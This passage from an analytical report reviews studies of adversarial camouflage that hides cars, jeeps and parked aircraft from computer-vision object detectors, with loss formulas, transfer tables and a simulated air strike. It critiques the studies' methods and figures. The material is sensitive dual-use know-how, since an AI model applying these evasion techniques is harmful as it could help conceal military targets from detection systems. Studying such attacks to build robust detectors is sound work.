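### Hiding a car from object detectors

Two earlier studies attacked detectors. In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tried to hide a car from them altogether. Wang, who also led the survey of physical attacks, was at Zhejiang University, and the seven other researchers were at the Academy of Military Science's Defense Innovation Institute.

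They used 12,500 pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, and replaced the car in each with a rendered car in the same position. The pattern covered everything except glass, tyres and lights. Like real paint, it replaced the colours underneath, whereas the rocket academy's patch added to them. The group computed the pattern on the detector YOLOv3, using three error terms to reduce the overlap between the detector's box and the car, the confidence that the box contains any object, and the score for "car".

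Wang and colleagues then tested the pattern on four other detectors. For the physical test, they printed it on a colour laser printer, stuck the pieces on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. They said they used a toy because they lacked funds and suitable conditions. The table shows how often each detector still found the car.

| Detector | Simulated car, original | Simulated car, camouflaged | Toy car, original | Toy car, camouflaged |
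|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1% | 32.1% | 100.0% | 65.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 34.0% | 88.9% | 24.3% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 28.7% | 78.5% | 29.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 30.8% | 96.5% | 29.2% |

The paper's text swaps the last figures for Faster R-CNN and SSD, but the difference is small. More importantly, YOLOv5 found the toy in almost two thirds of the photographs, although it failed about as often as the other detectors in simulation and comes from the same family as the detector used to compute the pattern. Good results in simulation therefore may not carry over even to a toy on a table.

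On simulated cars, the original DAS, which covers only the roof, bonnet and doors, left an average detection rate of 68%. The rate fell to 53% when the group extended DAS to the whole body, and to 31% with the group's own pattern. Covering more of the car therefore explains a good part of the gain, though DAS was also at a disadvantage because it had mainly targeted classifiers.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the pictures in which the camouflage failed. Each of the four detectors still found the car in 17% to 29% of the training pictures. At least one detector found it in 41%, but all four found it in almost none. The pattern's weak spots differ from one detector to the next, so running all four on the same picture would find the car more often than running any one alone, but would also produce more false alarms.

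In their distance test, the attack's success rate against YOLOv5 was nearly 100% close up, fell to between 69% and 92% at a middle distance, and returned to 100% in most directions at the longest. That rate counts only cars that the detector found before the attack, and there may have been very few of these at the longest distance, so the return to 100% probably does not mean that the camouflage worked better there.

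Duan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors*, tried to make a jeep register as a person. The group combined the same two army universities with Hunan University of Technology and the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state defence-electronics company. They attacked Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second assigns a label to each region. The computer fixes the $n$ most promising regions $p_i$ and averages the error over all of them:

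$$\arg\min_{c_{\text{adv}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}, p_i),\, y^{*}\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the detector's second stage. Many of the regions show the same jeep framed slightly differently, so the pattern must work under all these framings and is less likely to depend on chance details of one picture. The group tried values of $n$ from 50 to 300, and the attack grew stronger as $n$ rose.

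They tested the pattern on 400 pictures from a simulated street. In the table, 1 means the detector always found a car or truck, and 0 means it never did.

| Detector | Random texture, any direction | Camouflage, any direction | Camouflage, from the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with Inception-v2 (white-box) | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Faster R-CNN with VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
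| YOLOv3 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The random texture, a control that Yang and colleagues left out, had little effect, so the computed pattern itself must have misled the detectors. But its success depended heavily on the model. Replacing the layers that process the image raised the score from 0.06 to 0.53 in a detector of the same overall design. The camouflage did worse against every detector from the side, because the unpainted wheels are in full view. Duan and colleagues mapped which areas mattered to a network and found that its attention had moved from the painted body to the wheels.

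The whole-body pattern's advantage over patches was also uneven. A jeep with patches from a rival method, UPC, scored 0.69 from the side against YOLOv5 and 0.32 against YOLOv3, almost the same as the whole-body pattern. The physical test again used a 3D-printed jeep on a turntable and the detector the group had attacked, which recognised the vehicle more often as the camera moved away.

Duan and colleagues say they chose the label "person" because a vehicle that registers as a person is dangerous on a road. The disguise would be of doubtful value on a battlefield, since a drone may be looking for soldiers too.

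The detectors in both studies date from about 2015 to 2020, so the results apply to the software of that time. Researchers still use the work, including abroad. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, cites the study of coated camouflage.

### Newer rendering, and patterns that fail in some conditions

Civilian researchers have since examined why whole-vehicle patterns become less effective outside the simulator. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) identifies camera distance as one cause. The density of sampled texture points varies with how far away the camera is, so a calculation that combines near and far views treats parts of the texture unevenly.

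*R-PGA* (2026), by Lou, Liang and colleagues, mostly at Sun Yat-sen University, identifies two further weaknesses. Simulators such as CARLA simplify light and materials too much, and a good average result can hide failures in particular conditions, as in the example of the truck and its two patterns.

Lou and colleagues address the first problem by reconstructing the scene from photographs taken from several sides, using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs. They separate the vehicle's surface colour from the light that falls on it, so the computer can test one pattern under many kinds of light. To address the second problem, their method searches for the angles, distances and lighting in which the pattern fails and concentrates on those.

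The method reportedly lowers average detection precision by a further 6.56% in digital tests and 6.12% in physical tests compared with the best rival method. This is a moderate gain for a much more elaborate simulation. The work concerns self-driving cars, but a military designer could use the same technique to model a vehicle that has no ready-made computer model.

### Patterns for cameras and infrared sensors together

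Adding a second sensor, such as an infrared camera, is an obvious defence against printed colours. Infrared cameras record heat, so a pattern computed only for ordinary cameras may have no useful effect on them. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Three of the four researchers are at the Academy of Military Science, including Jiang Tingsong and Yao Wen, who also worked on FCA. The fourth is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

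In this study the group tested real cars instead of the earlier toys, but went back to using a flat patch. They printed patterns on foam boards 1.2 metres square, fixed the boards to car roofs and filmed the cars with commercial DJI drones that carry both kinds of camera.

The method relies on dark colours heating up more than light ones in the sun. Long and colleagues describe this with a heat balance, in which a surface at temperature $T_s$ radiates as much heat as it takes in from the sun and its surroundings:

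$$\varepsilon\sigma T_s^{4} = \alpha G + \varepsilon\sigma T_a^{4}$$

$\alpha$ is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. $G$ is the strength of the sunlight, $T_a$ is the air temperature and $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, with both temperatures in kelvin. The emissivity $\varepsilon$ is how strongly a surface radiates heat compared with a perfect radiator. With sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, air at 20°C and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula gives 110°C for black and 47°C for white. Real boards would stay much cooler because the formula ignores cooling by the air, but black would still be hotter than white.

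The group used both cameras to photograph boards printed with colour gradients, then trained a small network to predict the infrared brightness of each colour. The computer could then adjust one set of colours to mislead a detector in both kinds of picture. Without this network, the success rate in infrared against YOLOv5 fell from 73.8% to 20.7%.

In digital tests on one public set of drone pictures, the patch removed 57.5% to 70.4% of detections against the detector the group had used to compute it, and 45.2% to 57.4% against other detectors. Random patches removed at most 11.2%. The patch transferred fairly well between detectors, though the group had fine-tuned all of them on the same pictures.

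Long and colleagues mainly report the conditions in which the patches worked on the filmed cars. The cars went undetected from all sides, at distances from 10 or 20 metres to 90 or 100 metres, and at angles of up to 50 or 60 degrees between patch and camera. They also report success rates of 71.5% in visible light and 75.6% in infrared for a comparison they call a real-world test. But 71.5% is also their digital result for YOLOv5 on their own drone pictures, so it is unclear whether these figures come from the filmed cars.

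The formula also implies that the infrared pattern disappears at night, when $G$ is zero and black and white settle at the same temperature. Long and colleagues argue that sunlight is present in both sunny and cloudy weather, but armies depend most on infrared after dark.

Members of the same group have also turned to other sensors and tasks. Long and colleagues cite a 2024 attack on software that tracks several moving objects, a 2025 patch against visible and infrared detectors, and a 2025 attack on detectors that use point clouds, which are three-dimensional measurements from laser scanners.

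*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is not a PLA institution. The researchers criticise patterns that depend on temperature, such as CDUPatch, because wind, sunlight and the state of the vehicle all change the temperature. They build their pattern from materials with different emissivity. The patch resembles a dartboard, with a material for each field. An evolutionary algorithm searches for good combinations of materials by repeatedly mixing and altering the best designs. The usual method of making small adjustments would not work because there is no material halfway between, for example, aluminium and ceramic.

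A surface radiates $\varepsilon\sigma T^{4}$ watts per square metre. Polished aluminium has an emissivity ($\varepsilon$) of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90, so at equal temperature the ceramic radiates six times as much. Changes in the weather make both brighter or darker without changing this ratio. However, a surface that radiates little heat reflects a lot of it, and the camera records both. The table adds this reflection for a vehicle at 37°C in surroundings at 17°C.

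| Radiation in watts per square metre | Aluminium | Ceramic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own radiation at 7°C | 52 | 314 | 6.0 |
| Own radiation at 37°C | 79 | 471 | 6.0 |
| Own radiation at 37°C plus reflection of surroundings at 17°C | 419 | 511 | 1.2 |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the reflection but assume that a surface's own radiation dominates when the vehicle is warmer than its surroundings. This is wrong for the aluminium in the example, where four fifths of the radiation the camera records is reflected. If the vehicle and its surroundings have the same temperature, the contrast vanishes. The group tested the patch in simulation, using a formula for infrared brightness that includes only the surface's own radiation, so the simulated contrast is probably too strong. A roof panel would keep more of that contrast under a clear, cold sky than under trees or low cloud.

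## Patches for aircraft and ground units seen from drones and satellites

Seen from above, a vehicle or an aircraft may be only a few dozen pixels long. In a satellite picture where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a 15-metre fighter is 50 pixels long, and a patch 3 metres square on its back is 10 pixels wide. The camera blends the detail within each pixel into a single colour, so the designer has about 100 coloured dots to mislead the detector. Overhead targets vary in size as well as direction, and an airliner may be four times as long as a fighter in the same picture.

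Patches seen from above are in one respect easier to design than camouflage that hides a jeep from a street camera, because a flat pattern on a wing or on the ground stays in view. The designer therefore often does not need a three-dimensional model of the target. Chinese universities have published many studies of such patches, usually for parked aircraft. These studies cover only optical images, because printed colours do not affect radar images, which other researchers attack with different methods.

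### A patch that grows with the aircraft

In *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (2021), Lu, Li and colleagues aim to use small patches instead of the large camouflage nets that now cover aircraft. They work at Central South University, a civilian university in Changsha, and China's National Natural Science Foundation funded the study.

Their starting point is that a patch of fixed size has little effect on a large aircraft and completely covers a small one, in which case nobody can tell whether the pattern or the covering hid it. They therefore resize the patch for each aircraft. The rule for the width is:

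$$\text{scale}_w = \frac{\sqrt{(w/4)^{\alpha}}}{\text{patch}_w}$$

Here $w$ is the width of the aircraft in pixels and $\text{patch}_w$ is the patch's initial width, which was 30 in the main tests. Lu and colleagues do not give the value of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 2, the power and the root cancel out and the patch is a quarter as wide as the aircraft, so an aircraft 80 pixels wide gets a patch 20 pixels wide. The same rule sets the height, so the patch would cover about 6% of the box around the aircraft.

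The attack aims to lower the YOLOv3 detector's confidence that a box contains any object. For each box, the detector multiplies this confidence by the probability of each category. If the object confidence is 0.90 and the probability of "aircraft" is 0.95, the aircraft score is 0.86. Lowering the object confidence to 0.30 reduces the score to 0.29, which can be low enough for the software to drop the box.

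To lower that confidence, Lu and colleagues edit the answer key. In ordinary training, the error is large when the detector reports an object where the key lists none. They delete the aircraft from the key, keep the detector's weights fixed and let the computer adjust the patch until the error is small. For a box with object confidence $C$ and no object in the key, the error is, up to a constant factor:

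$$-\ln(1 - C)$$

This penalty is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.90 and 0.36 at 0.30, so it falls as the detector becomes less confident about each aircraft. Ships, harbours and other objects keep their labels, so the penalty rises if the detector misses them. In the tests, average precision for these other categories fell by only 1.4 points in one image collection and 3.3 in another.

The group used three public collections: DOTA, which the Dutch researchers had also used; NWPU VHR-10, with 800 pictures; and RSOD, with 976. It computed the patch from a third of the aircraft pictures in each collection and tested it on the rest. For comparison, the group tested an earlier method for hiding people from surveillance cameras, resizing its patch by the same rule, and a method that puts its patch in the corner of the picture. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision for aircraft.

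| Collection | No patch | Patch of Lu and colleagues | Surveillance-camera method | Patch in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 93.1% | 44.9% | 65.4% | 91.4% |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 88.1% | 64.2% | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| RSOD | 92.0% | 71.8% | 78.3% | 83.9% |

The patch worked best on DOTA, but the detector still found 52% of the aircraft there, compared with 98% without it. On the other two collections, the detector found at least two thirds.

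Lu and colleagues did not test a patch of random colours, but the surveillance-camera method gives a rough idea of how much of the drop could come from covering the aircraft. On DOTA, its patch lowered the detector's score by 27.7 points at the same size. Covering is unlikely to account for more than that, so the new pattern probably accounts for at least 20.5 of the 48.2 points.

The group took the pictures for computing and testing the patch from the collections' training sets, on which it had apparently also trained the detectors. Detectors usually do better on pictures they were trained on than on new ones, so the 93.1% is probably higher than it would be in real use, and the patch might do somewhat better on unfamiliar pictures.

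A test of the patch's initial size gives some idea of how fine the print has to be. The rule fixes the patch's area on the aircraft, so a larger initial patch only puts more dots in the same space. Average precision was 62.3% with a patch of 10 by 10 dots, 44.9% with 30 by 30, and 49.0% with 50 by 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger patches picked up noise-like dots during the calculation. Extra detail would also be lost whenever the software shrinks the patch to fit a small aircraft.

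The patch also worked against other detectors, but less well than against YOLOv3 in the DOTA test. Average precision on DOTA fell from 97.2% to 73.7% with YOLOv5 and from 81.5% to 61.0% with Faster R-CNN. Over all three collections, the average loss was 23.8 points for YOLOv5 and 19.0 for Faster R-CNN. Because YOLOv5 belongs to the same family as YOLOv3, Lu and colleagues conclude that a patch transfers better between similar detectors. These figures do not support that conclusion, because Faster R-CNN was less accurate to begin with and both detectors lost almost exactly a quarter of their original precision.

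In the most realistic test, Lu and colleagues changed both the detector and the image collection used to train it, and the loss was 12.7 to 24.3 points. That would leave most aircraft visible to the software. Even this test may overstate the patch's effect, because DOTA and NWPU VHR-10 both contain pictures from Google Earth. The test was also entirely digital, and the researchers acknowledge that the edges of the pasted patch do not blend well with the aircraft.

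### Ten detectors of different ages

How well a patch works depends heavily on which detector it is used against. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) at Northwestern Polytechnical University compared ten detectors, from YOLOv2 to Swin Transformer, a newer design that uses the same type of network as large language models. They trained the detectors on one dataset, DOTA, and computed the patches on another, RSOD, which avoids the overlap in the Changsha study.

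Their method, AP-PA, also scales the patch to the aircraft, and while computing it they varied rotation, light, size and noise. As its measure of error, the surveillance-camera method uses only the highest object confidence in a picture, whereas AP-PA uses the average over all detected objects. If three aircraft score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the older method lowers only the 0.9 until another score is higher, while AP-PA lowers all three at every step. The gain was modest for most detectors. With YOLOv3, for example, average precision fell to 59.2% instead of 63.1%. The gain was larger with Faster R-CNN, where average precision fell to 32.9% instead of 46.9%.

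Lian and colleagues put patches on the aircraft or a short distance from it. The noise control and the scale are the same as in the Dutch study, so 100% again means no effect. All the computed patches in the table are digital white-box attacks.

| Detector | Noise patch on aircraft | Computed patch on aircraft | Computed patch beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
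| YOLOv5n (smallest version) | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5x (largest version) | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

According to the abstract, average precision drops by up to 87.86 points in white-box attacks and 85.48 in black-box ones. Both figures are for YOLOv2 and are measured relative to the noise patch. Patches on the aircraft were much less effective against every other detector. Swin Transformer's average precision was only 15 points lower than with the noise patch, even though the designers had full access to the model.

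In the Dutch study, Adhikari and colleagues attacked only YOLOv2, which turned out to be the most vulnerable of these ten detectors. A reconnaissance system with a newer detector would probably have found many more of their aircraft.

Patches on the aircraft also transferred poorly to Swin Transformer. Those computed on the other nine detectors left it at 79% to 86%, compared with 89% for random noise. Lian and colleagues found that related detectors, such as the four larger versions of YOLOv5, produce patches that look alike, while detectors with different designs produce quite different patterns.

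Even with white-box access, the patch computed on YOLOv5n reduced that detector's performance less than most patches computed on other detectors did. The calculation probably reached a poor solution, and the choice of starting colours or step size may matter as much as access to the model.

A patch beside the aircraft worked better than one on top of it against several newer detectors, including all five versions of YOLOv5. The group considered a noise control unnecessary for the patch beside the aircraft because it covers none of the aircraft. The Dutch control supports this, but on a crowded airfield a patch beside one aircraft may cover part of another.

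### A pattern on the ground round the aircraft

If something next to an aircraft can make a detector miss it, a designer can leave the aircraft unpainted and put the pattern on the ground instead. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), at the same university, developed this idea in *CBA*, short for Contextual Background Attack. The printed mat lies under the aircraft and fills the area around its outline.

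*Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023), a shorter companion paper, gives three reasons to expect this to work: surroundings affect aerial detection, larger patterns have stronger effects, and so do patterns closer to the target. A mat can be as large as the aircraft and touch its whole outline, whereas a patch on the aircraft must stay small to avoid covering it.

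An aircraft's surroundings matter because of how detectors process a picture. Each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so after many layers a single score depends on an area much larger than the aircraft. Detectors also learn any regularity that helps during training, and parked aircraft usually stand on plain grey concrete. A detector may therefore use the contrast between wing and concrete as evidence of an aircraft. A mat of strong colours removes that contrast and adds false evidence along the entire edge. Maps of one detector's attention highlighted the area round the aircraft, though such maps only roughly indicate what a network relies on.

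Lian and colleagues first photographed a model aircraft against a black backdrop and had software extract its outline. They then combined the photograph and the computed pattern:

$$p = p^{0} \odot M_{\text{ac}} + p^{*} \odot M_{\text{bg}}$$

The photograph is $p^{0}$ and the pattern is $p^{*}$. $M_{\text{ac}}$ is a mask of the aircraft's outline, and $M_{\text{bg}}$ is the reverse mask. In every round, the computer changes the colours only where $M_{\text{bg}}$ is one, so the aircraft keeps its normal appearance.

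This picture was hard to fit over real aircraft in satellite images because their shapes and viewing angles vary, so the group pasted the mat, with its model aircraft, next to them instead. The error then included the scores of the aircraft on the mat and those beside it, so the computer learned colours that lower both scores.

For the physical test, the group printed the mats on an office colour laser printer and used scale models of aircraft. The detailed results list 18 targets. A mat printed in one piece is about the size of a sheet of office paper, so this was a tabletop version of an airfield. The group ran 20 detectors on the pictures and compared the mats with AP-PA patches on and beside the aircraft. The table shows the average precision of other detectors against patterns computed on Swin Transformer, so these are black-box results.

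| Detector | No pattern | Patch beside aircraft | Patch on aircraft | Mat round aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 86.2% | 88.1% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 67.6% | 44.3% |
| YOLOv5x | 90.9% | 89.2% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 93.8% | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| RetinaNet | 98.8% | 85.7% | 51.8% | 6.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 93.3% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 21.7% |
| VarifocalNet | 92.1% | 82.9% | 55.6% | 34.3% |
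| Average of all 19 other detectors | 91% | 82% | 57% | 26% |

This is the strongest evidence of physical transfer among the overhead studies, but results varied with the detector used to compute the mat. A mat computed on SSD reduced the other 19 detectors to an average of only 9%, while one computed on YOLOv2 had almost no effect on most later YOLO versions. A designer could compute several mats, test them on a range of public detectors and choose the best.

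The table also shows that patches beside the aircraft worked less well in front of a camera than in the earlier digital test. A patch computed on Swin Transformer had cut YOLOv2 to 47% in image files, but in the physical test it left YOLOv2 at 88%, slightly above the figure for no patch. The mats did better in the physical test than in the digital one, where the mat computed on Swin Transformer left Swin Transformer at 60% and YOLOv5x at 77%, hardly better than the patches. However, the digital test scored aircraft next to the mat, while the physical test used aircraft placed on it, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

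The mat had an advantage over the patches because it was larger, and a larger printed area usually makes an attack stronger. The comparison also included no mat of random colours. Any garish surface might confuse a detector trained on concrete backgrounds, so some of the fall from 91% to 26% may come from the strange background rather than the calculated pattern. With only 18 targets, a few missed aircraft also change the result considerably, which may help explain the many exact zeros in the published figures.

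A full-size fighter that fits in a box of 15 by 10 metres would need a printed mat of about 150 square metres, so the method would lose much of the advantage over camouflage nets that Lu and colleagues had hoped for. The mat protects the aircraft only while it is parked in the right place, and an empty mat would show an analyst where aircraft normally stand. But ground crews would not have to paint or cover the aircraft, and could replace a mat when an opponent changes detectors.

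Lian and colleagues describe the work as a way to measure and improve the robustness of aerial detectors, and they list search and rescue, surveying and environmental monitoring as uses. They published their code and the patch set, so people who build detectors can use the patches for adversarial training.

### A patch that looks like rust

A brightly coloured mat or patch may evade detection software but still attract a person's attention. IQT has also trained a separate detector to find such patches in satellite pictures. In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to make the pattern look like rust on old metal.

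One method of making patches combines an attention map with style transfer. The map shows which parts of the object contribute most to its detection, and a preset limit confines the patch to those parts. Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another, then makes the patch look like rust. The calculation balances how natural the patch looks against how well it hides the object from the detector.

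Deng and colleagues measure appearance with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. The size in this table is evidently the patch's share of the object's area.

| Patch size | Attack success | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 7.7% | 0.985 |
| 10.2% | 61.5% | 0.917 |
| 13.5% | 95.7% | 0.913 |
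| 20.4% | 96.2% | 0.897 |
| 40.0% | 97.1% | 0.812 |

The patch almost always failed at a size of 6% and almost always worked at 13.5%. Larger patches worked little better, so 13.5% is a sensible compromise for this test. A high score on the similarity index is limited evidence of good camouflage, because a small patch leaves most of the picture unchanged and scores well almost automatically. A person who looks at the patch itself might still find it odd. Rust is also a more plausible disguise for an old truck than for a fighter aircraft.

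These figures come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs taken mostly from the ground. The study's only result for overhead images is a 78.2% success rate on the aerial pictures of NWPU VHR-10. That test did not involve a printed patch.

In the physical test, which also used COCO, the patch succeeded in 70.6% of cases indoors and 65.3% outdoors. Deng and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods. One covered 24% of the object and succeeded in 72.7% of cases indoors and 56.7% outdoors. The other, NaturalAE, covered the whole object and succeeded in 62.0% of cases indoors and 72.0% outdoors. Averaged over both settings, the three success rates are close, at 68%, 65% and 67%, but the rust patch makes a smaller and less conspicuous change.

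The study's combined score makes the difference look much larger, at 25.0 for the rust patch, 8.7 for the 24% patch and 2.5 for NaturalAE. All three values fit a formula that multiplies average success by similarity and divides by patch size. Under that formula, a method that covers the whole object scores poorly however many objects it hides. NaturalAE's better outdoor result might matter more to an army that can paint an entire vehicle.

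Preparing the pattern for physical conditions raised the success rate from 22.0% to 70.6%, while the similarity index fell only from 0.889 to 0.858.

### Changing height, light and haze

A drone adds a further difficulty because it can change height during a single flight. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* (2022) addresses this with pictures taken from 25 to 120 metres by a DJI Mini 2, a small consumer drone. A patch that is 48 pixels wide from 25 metres is 10 pixels wide from 120 metres and covers about a twenty-third as many pixels. The researchers therefore resize the patch to match the height recorded for each picture as they calculate its design, and look for one pattern that works across the whole range.

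This is more realistic than scaling the patch to each aircraft, as Lu and colleagues do. A printed patch has a fixed size in metres, so a unit using the Changsha method on a mixed fleet would have to print a different size for each type of aircraft. Each patch's size in the image would still change with the drone's altitude.

Height also affects colour. The light, the air and the camera alter the colours of everything in a satellite picture, but a pattern pasted in afterwards keeps its original saturated colours. The computer then optimises a pattern that no camera would record in that form. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024), from Beihang University in Beijing, addresses this by matching the pasted patch to the imaging conditions of its background before the detector scores the picture. The researchers tested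 the method in three-dimensional scenes from a graphics engine.

The university continued this work with *Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes physical camouflage designed to blend into its surroundings as well as mislead the detector. These aims conflict, because muted colours that suit concrete or grass leave the computer fewer ways to change a detector's score.

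## A simulated air strike against a camouflaged airfield (2022)

Failing to detect an aircraft matters to a commander only if it changes what happens next, so Chen traced the effects through a whole attack, first as an argument and then in a computer wargame. Chen claims to be the first to do so. The article appeared in June 2022 at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and cites research backed by the US Army as a precedent. Defense One (2025) reports that PLA writers also discuss attacking algorithms with specially made inputs.

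### Adding up the kill chain

Chen takes the six steps of the kill chain from an American manual on joint targeting and treats the total time as a simple sum:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{Find}} + T_{\text{Fix}} + T_{\text{Track}} + T_{\text{Target}} + T_{\text{Engage}} + T_{\text{Assess}}$$

AI shortens the steps in which people would otherwise work through large amounts of data. A camouflage pattern on the target can lengthen those steps again only if a sensor picks it up. Software that reads an order and sends a drone to an area receives no sensor data on the target, so a pattern cannot mislead it directly. The table shows the steps at which Chen thinks a pattern can enter the data.

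| Step | Where the pattern enters | What it disturbs | Longer in Chen's formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | First search of the area | Choice of possible targets, allocation of sensors | Yes |
| Fix | Closer look for precise data | Classification and identification | Yes, possibly without end |
| Track | Continuous observation | Nothing yet, but the data go on to later steps | No |
| Target | Continuous observation | Priorities, timing, constraints, estimates of collateral damage | Yes |
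| Engage | Contact during the battle | Control of the attack | No |
| Assess | Contact during the battle | Judgement of whether the strike worked | Yes |

The entry for Engage is inconsistent. Chen writes that a pattern can stop the attack from proceeding normally, but leaves the time for that step unchanged.

The argument is most convincing for Find and Fix, where software has to recognise objects in pictures. For Target, Chen claims that an attacker can disrupt any AI module at will, which goes well beyond what the camouflage studies found. Software that ranks targets would probably work from a list of labels and positions. A camouflage pattern could put a wrong label on that list, and an early-warning aircraft labelled as an airliner might lose its priority, but the attacker would have little control over how the software ranks everything else.

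The sum also leaves out what people do when the software fails. Suppose an attack takes 35 minutes without AI, including 10 for Find and 5 for Fix. AI cuts these two steps to 1 minute each and speeds up others, reducing the total to 13 minutes. If a pattern makes the software fail at both steps and people then do them by hand, the total rises by 15 minutes to 28. The attacker loses most of the time saved but is still faster than without AI. The delay becomes unlimited only if nobody notices the failure or nobody is available to take over.

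### The two games

Chen played out the attack in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame. INDSR, a Taiwanese defence research institute, uses the professional edition in its own work.

The blue side has reconnaissance satellites, an RQ-180 stealth reconnaissance drone, an E-3 early-warning aircraft and F-35 fighters. Its mission is to attack targets on an airfield that the red side defends with F-22 fighters and ground-based air defences. Both sides fly American aircraft, although red usually represents China's own side in Chinese exercises.

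In the first game the airfield has no pattern. The RQ-180 locates the target almost at once and begins to track it. The F-35s take off and head for the position it sent. Red's air defences try to intercept them and the F-22s take off, but the F-35s destroy the target.

In the second game, Chen assumes that red has put adversarial examples on the target's surface, for instance as textures or with spotlights. The drone scans the buildings and sends the data to an AI module, which does not recognise the buildings as a target, so the drone stops observing them. Blue's commander knows from other intelligence that there is a target in the area and sends the drone back, but the module fails again. At about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) the drone identifies the target, but red's air defences quickly shoot it down. Red now knows what blue intends, and blue abandons the attack.

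| Measure | Without pattern | With assumed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Location time | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition used | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Total mission time | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Result | Target destroyed | Attack abandoned |

It would be misleading to say that the pattern made detection 358 times slower, because a detection time of one second means little more than that the target was in view when the game began. The mission times are not directly comparable either, since six minutes is how long blue took to destroy the target, while 31 minutes is presumably how long it continued before giving up.

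Chen does not make clear which side used the ammunition. The account of the second game also explains only one of the four lost aircraft, the drone. The other three may have been F-35s, but that would mean the strike had already begun when the commander called it off.

The bases must have been close together. A fighter flying at 600 knots covers 60 nautical miles in six minutes, and these fighters had to take off first. Long-range weapons could have covered some of the distance. Surprise may have helped blue more over such a short distance than it would in a longer operation, where red would have more time to see the fighters coming.

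### A number instead of a pattern

Chen represented the deception with a coefficient, $\epsilon$, rather than with a computed pattern and an image-recognition model. The coefficient is 1 when the reconnaissance aircraft can fully detect and identify the target, and Chen set it to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 for the second game. The game therefore shows what might follow if the deception worked, but provides no evidence that it would.

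Chen does not report which value was drawn or how the software applied it, and either could decide the result. Suppose $\epsilon$ is the chance of recognising the target at each look, and the drone looks once a minute. The chance that the first five looks all fail is $(1-\epsilon)^5$. This is 59% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, 3% when it is 0.5, and one in 100,000 when it is 0.9. A delay of about six minutes would therefore be ordinary at the low end of Chen's range and almost impossible at the high end.

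The account of the game fits better with a coefficient that shortened the drone's range, since the drone had to fly much closer before it recognised the target. If so, the value was probably low. A value of 0.9 would presumably have shortened the range by only about a tenth. The drone had recognised the base's buildings from its starting position in the first game, so with such a small reduction it would hardly have needed to come within 3 nautical miles.

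Published measurements could have narrowed the range. Based on the results already described, the value would be about 0.26 for one of the mats of Lian and colleagues and 0.76 for the patch of Lu and colleagues against YOLOv5, and games played with these two values might end quite differently. These figures would still be rough substitutes, because average precision over a set of pictures is not the chance that an approaching drone will recognise a target. They also concern aircraft, whereas Chen's drone fails to recognise buildings.

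Chen reports one game for each condition and mentions no repeats. Chance affects who gets shot down in a wargame, so two games cannot separate the effect of the coefficient from luck. Playing many games with the coefficient fixed at 0.1, then at 0.2 and so on, would have shown how well a pattern must work before blue starts to lose.

### Why blue had no other way to find an airfield

An airfield is an odd target for this test because it does not move, its runways are visible from space, and an attacker would normally have its coordinates before the war. American doctrine applies the six-step chain mainly to targets that emerge during operations, such as a mobile missile launcher. Camouflage might still hide which building holds the command post or which shelters contain aircraft, but Chen's account does not include that detail.

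Blue's commander knows that a target is there but lacks confirmation from the AI module, and the only response in the game is to send the drone closer. Blue loses the drone and the element of surprise because of this decision. If the drone had stayed out of range, a 12-minute delay alone would not have caused either loss.

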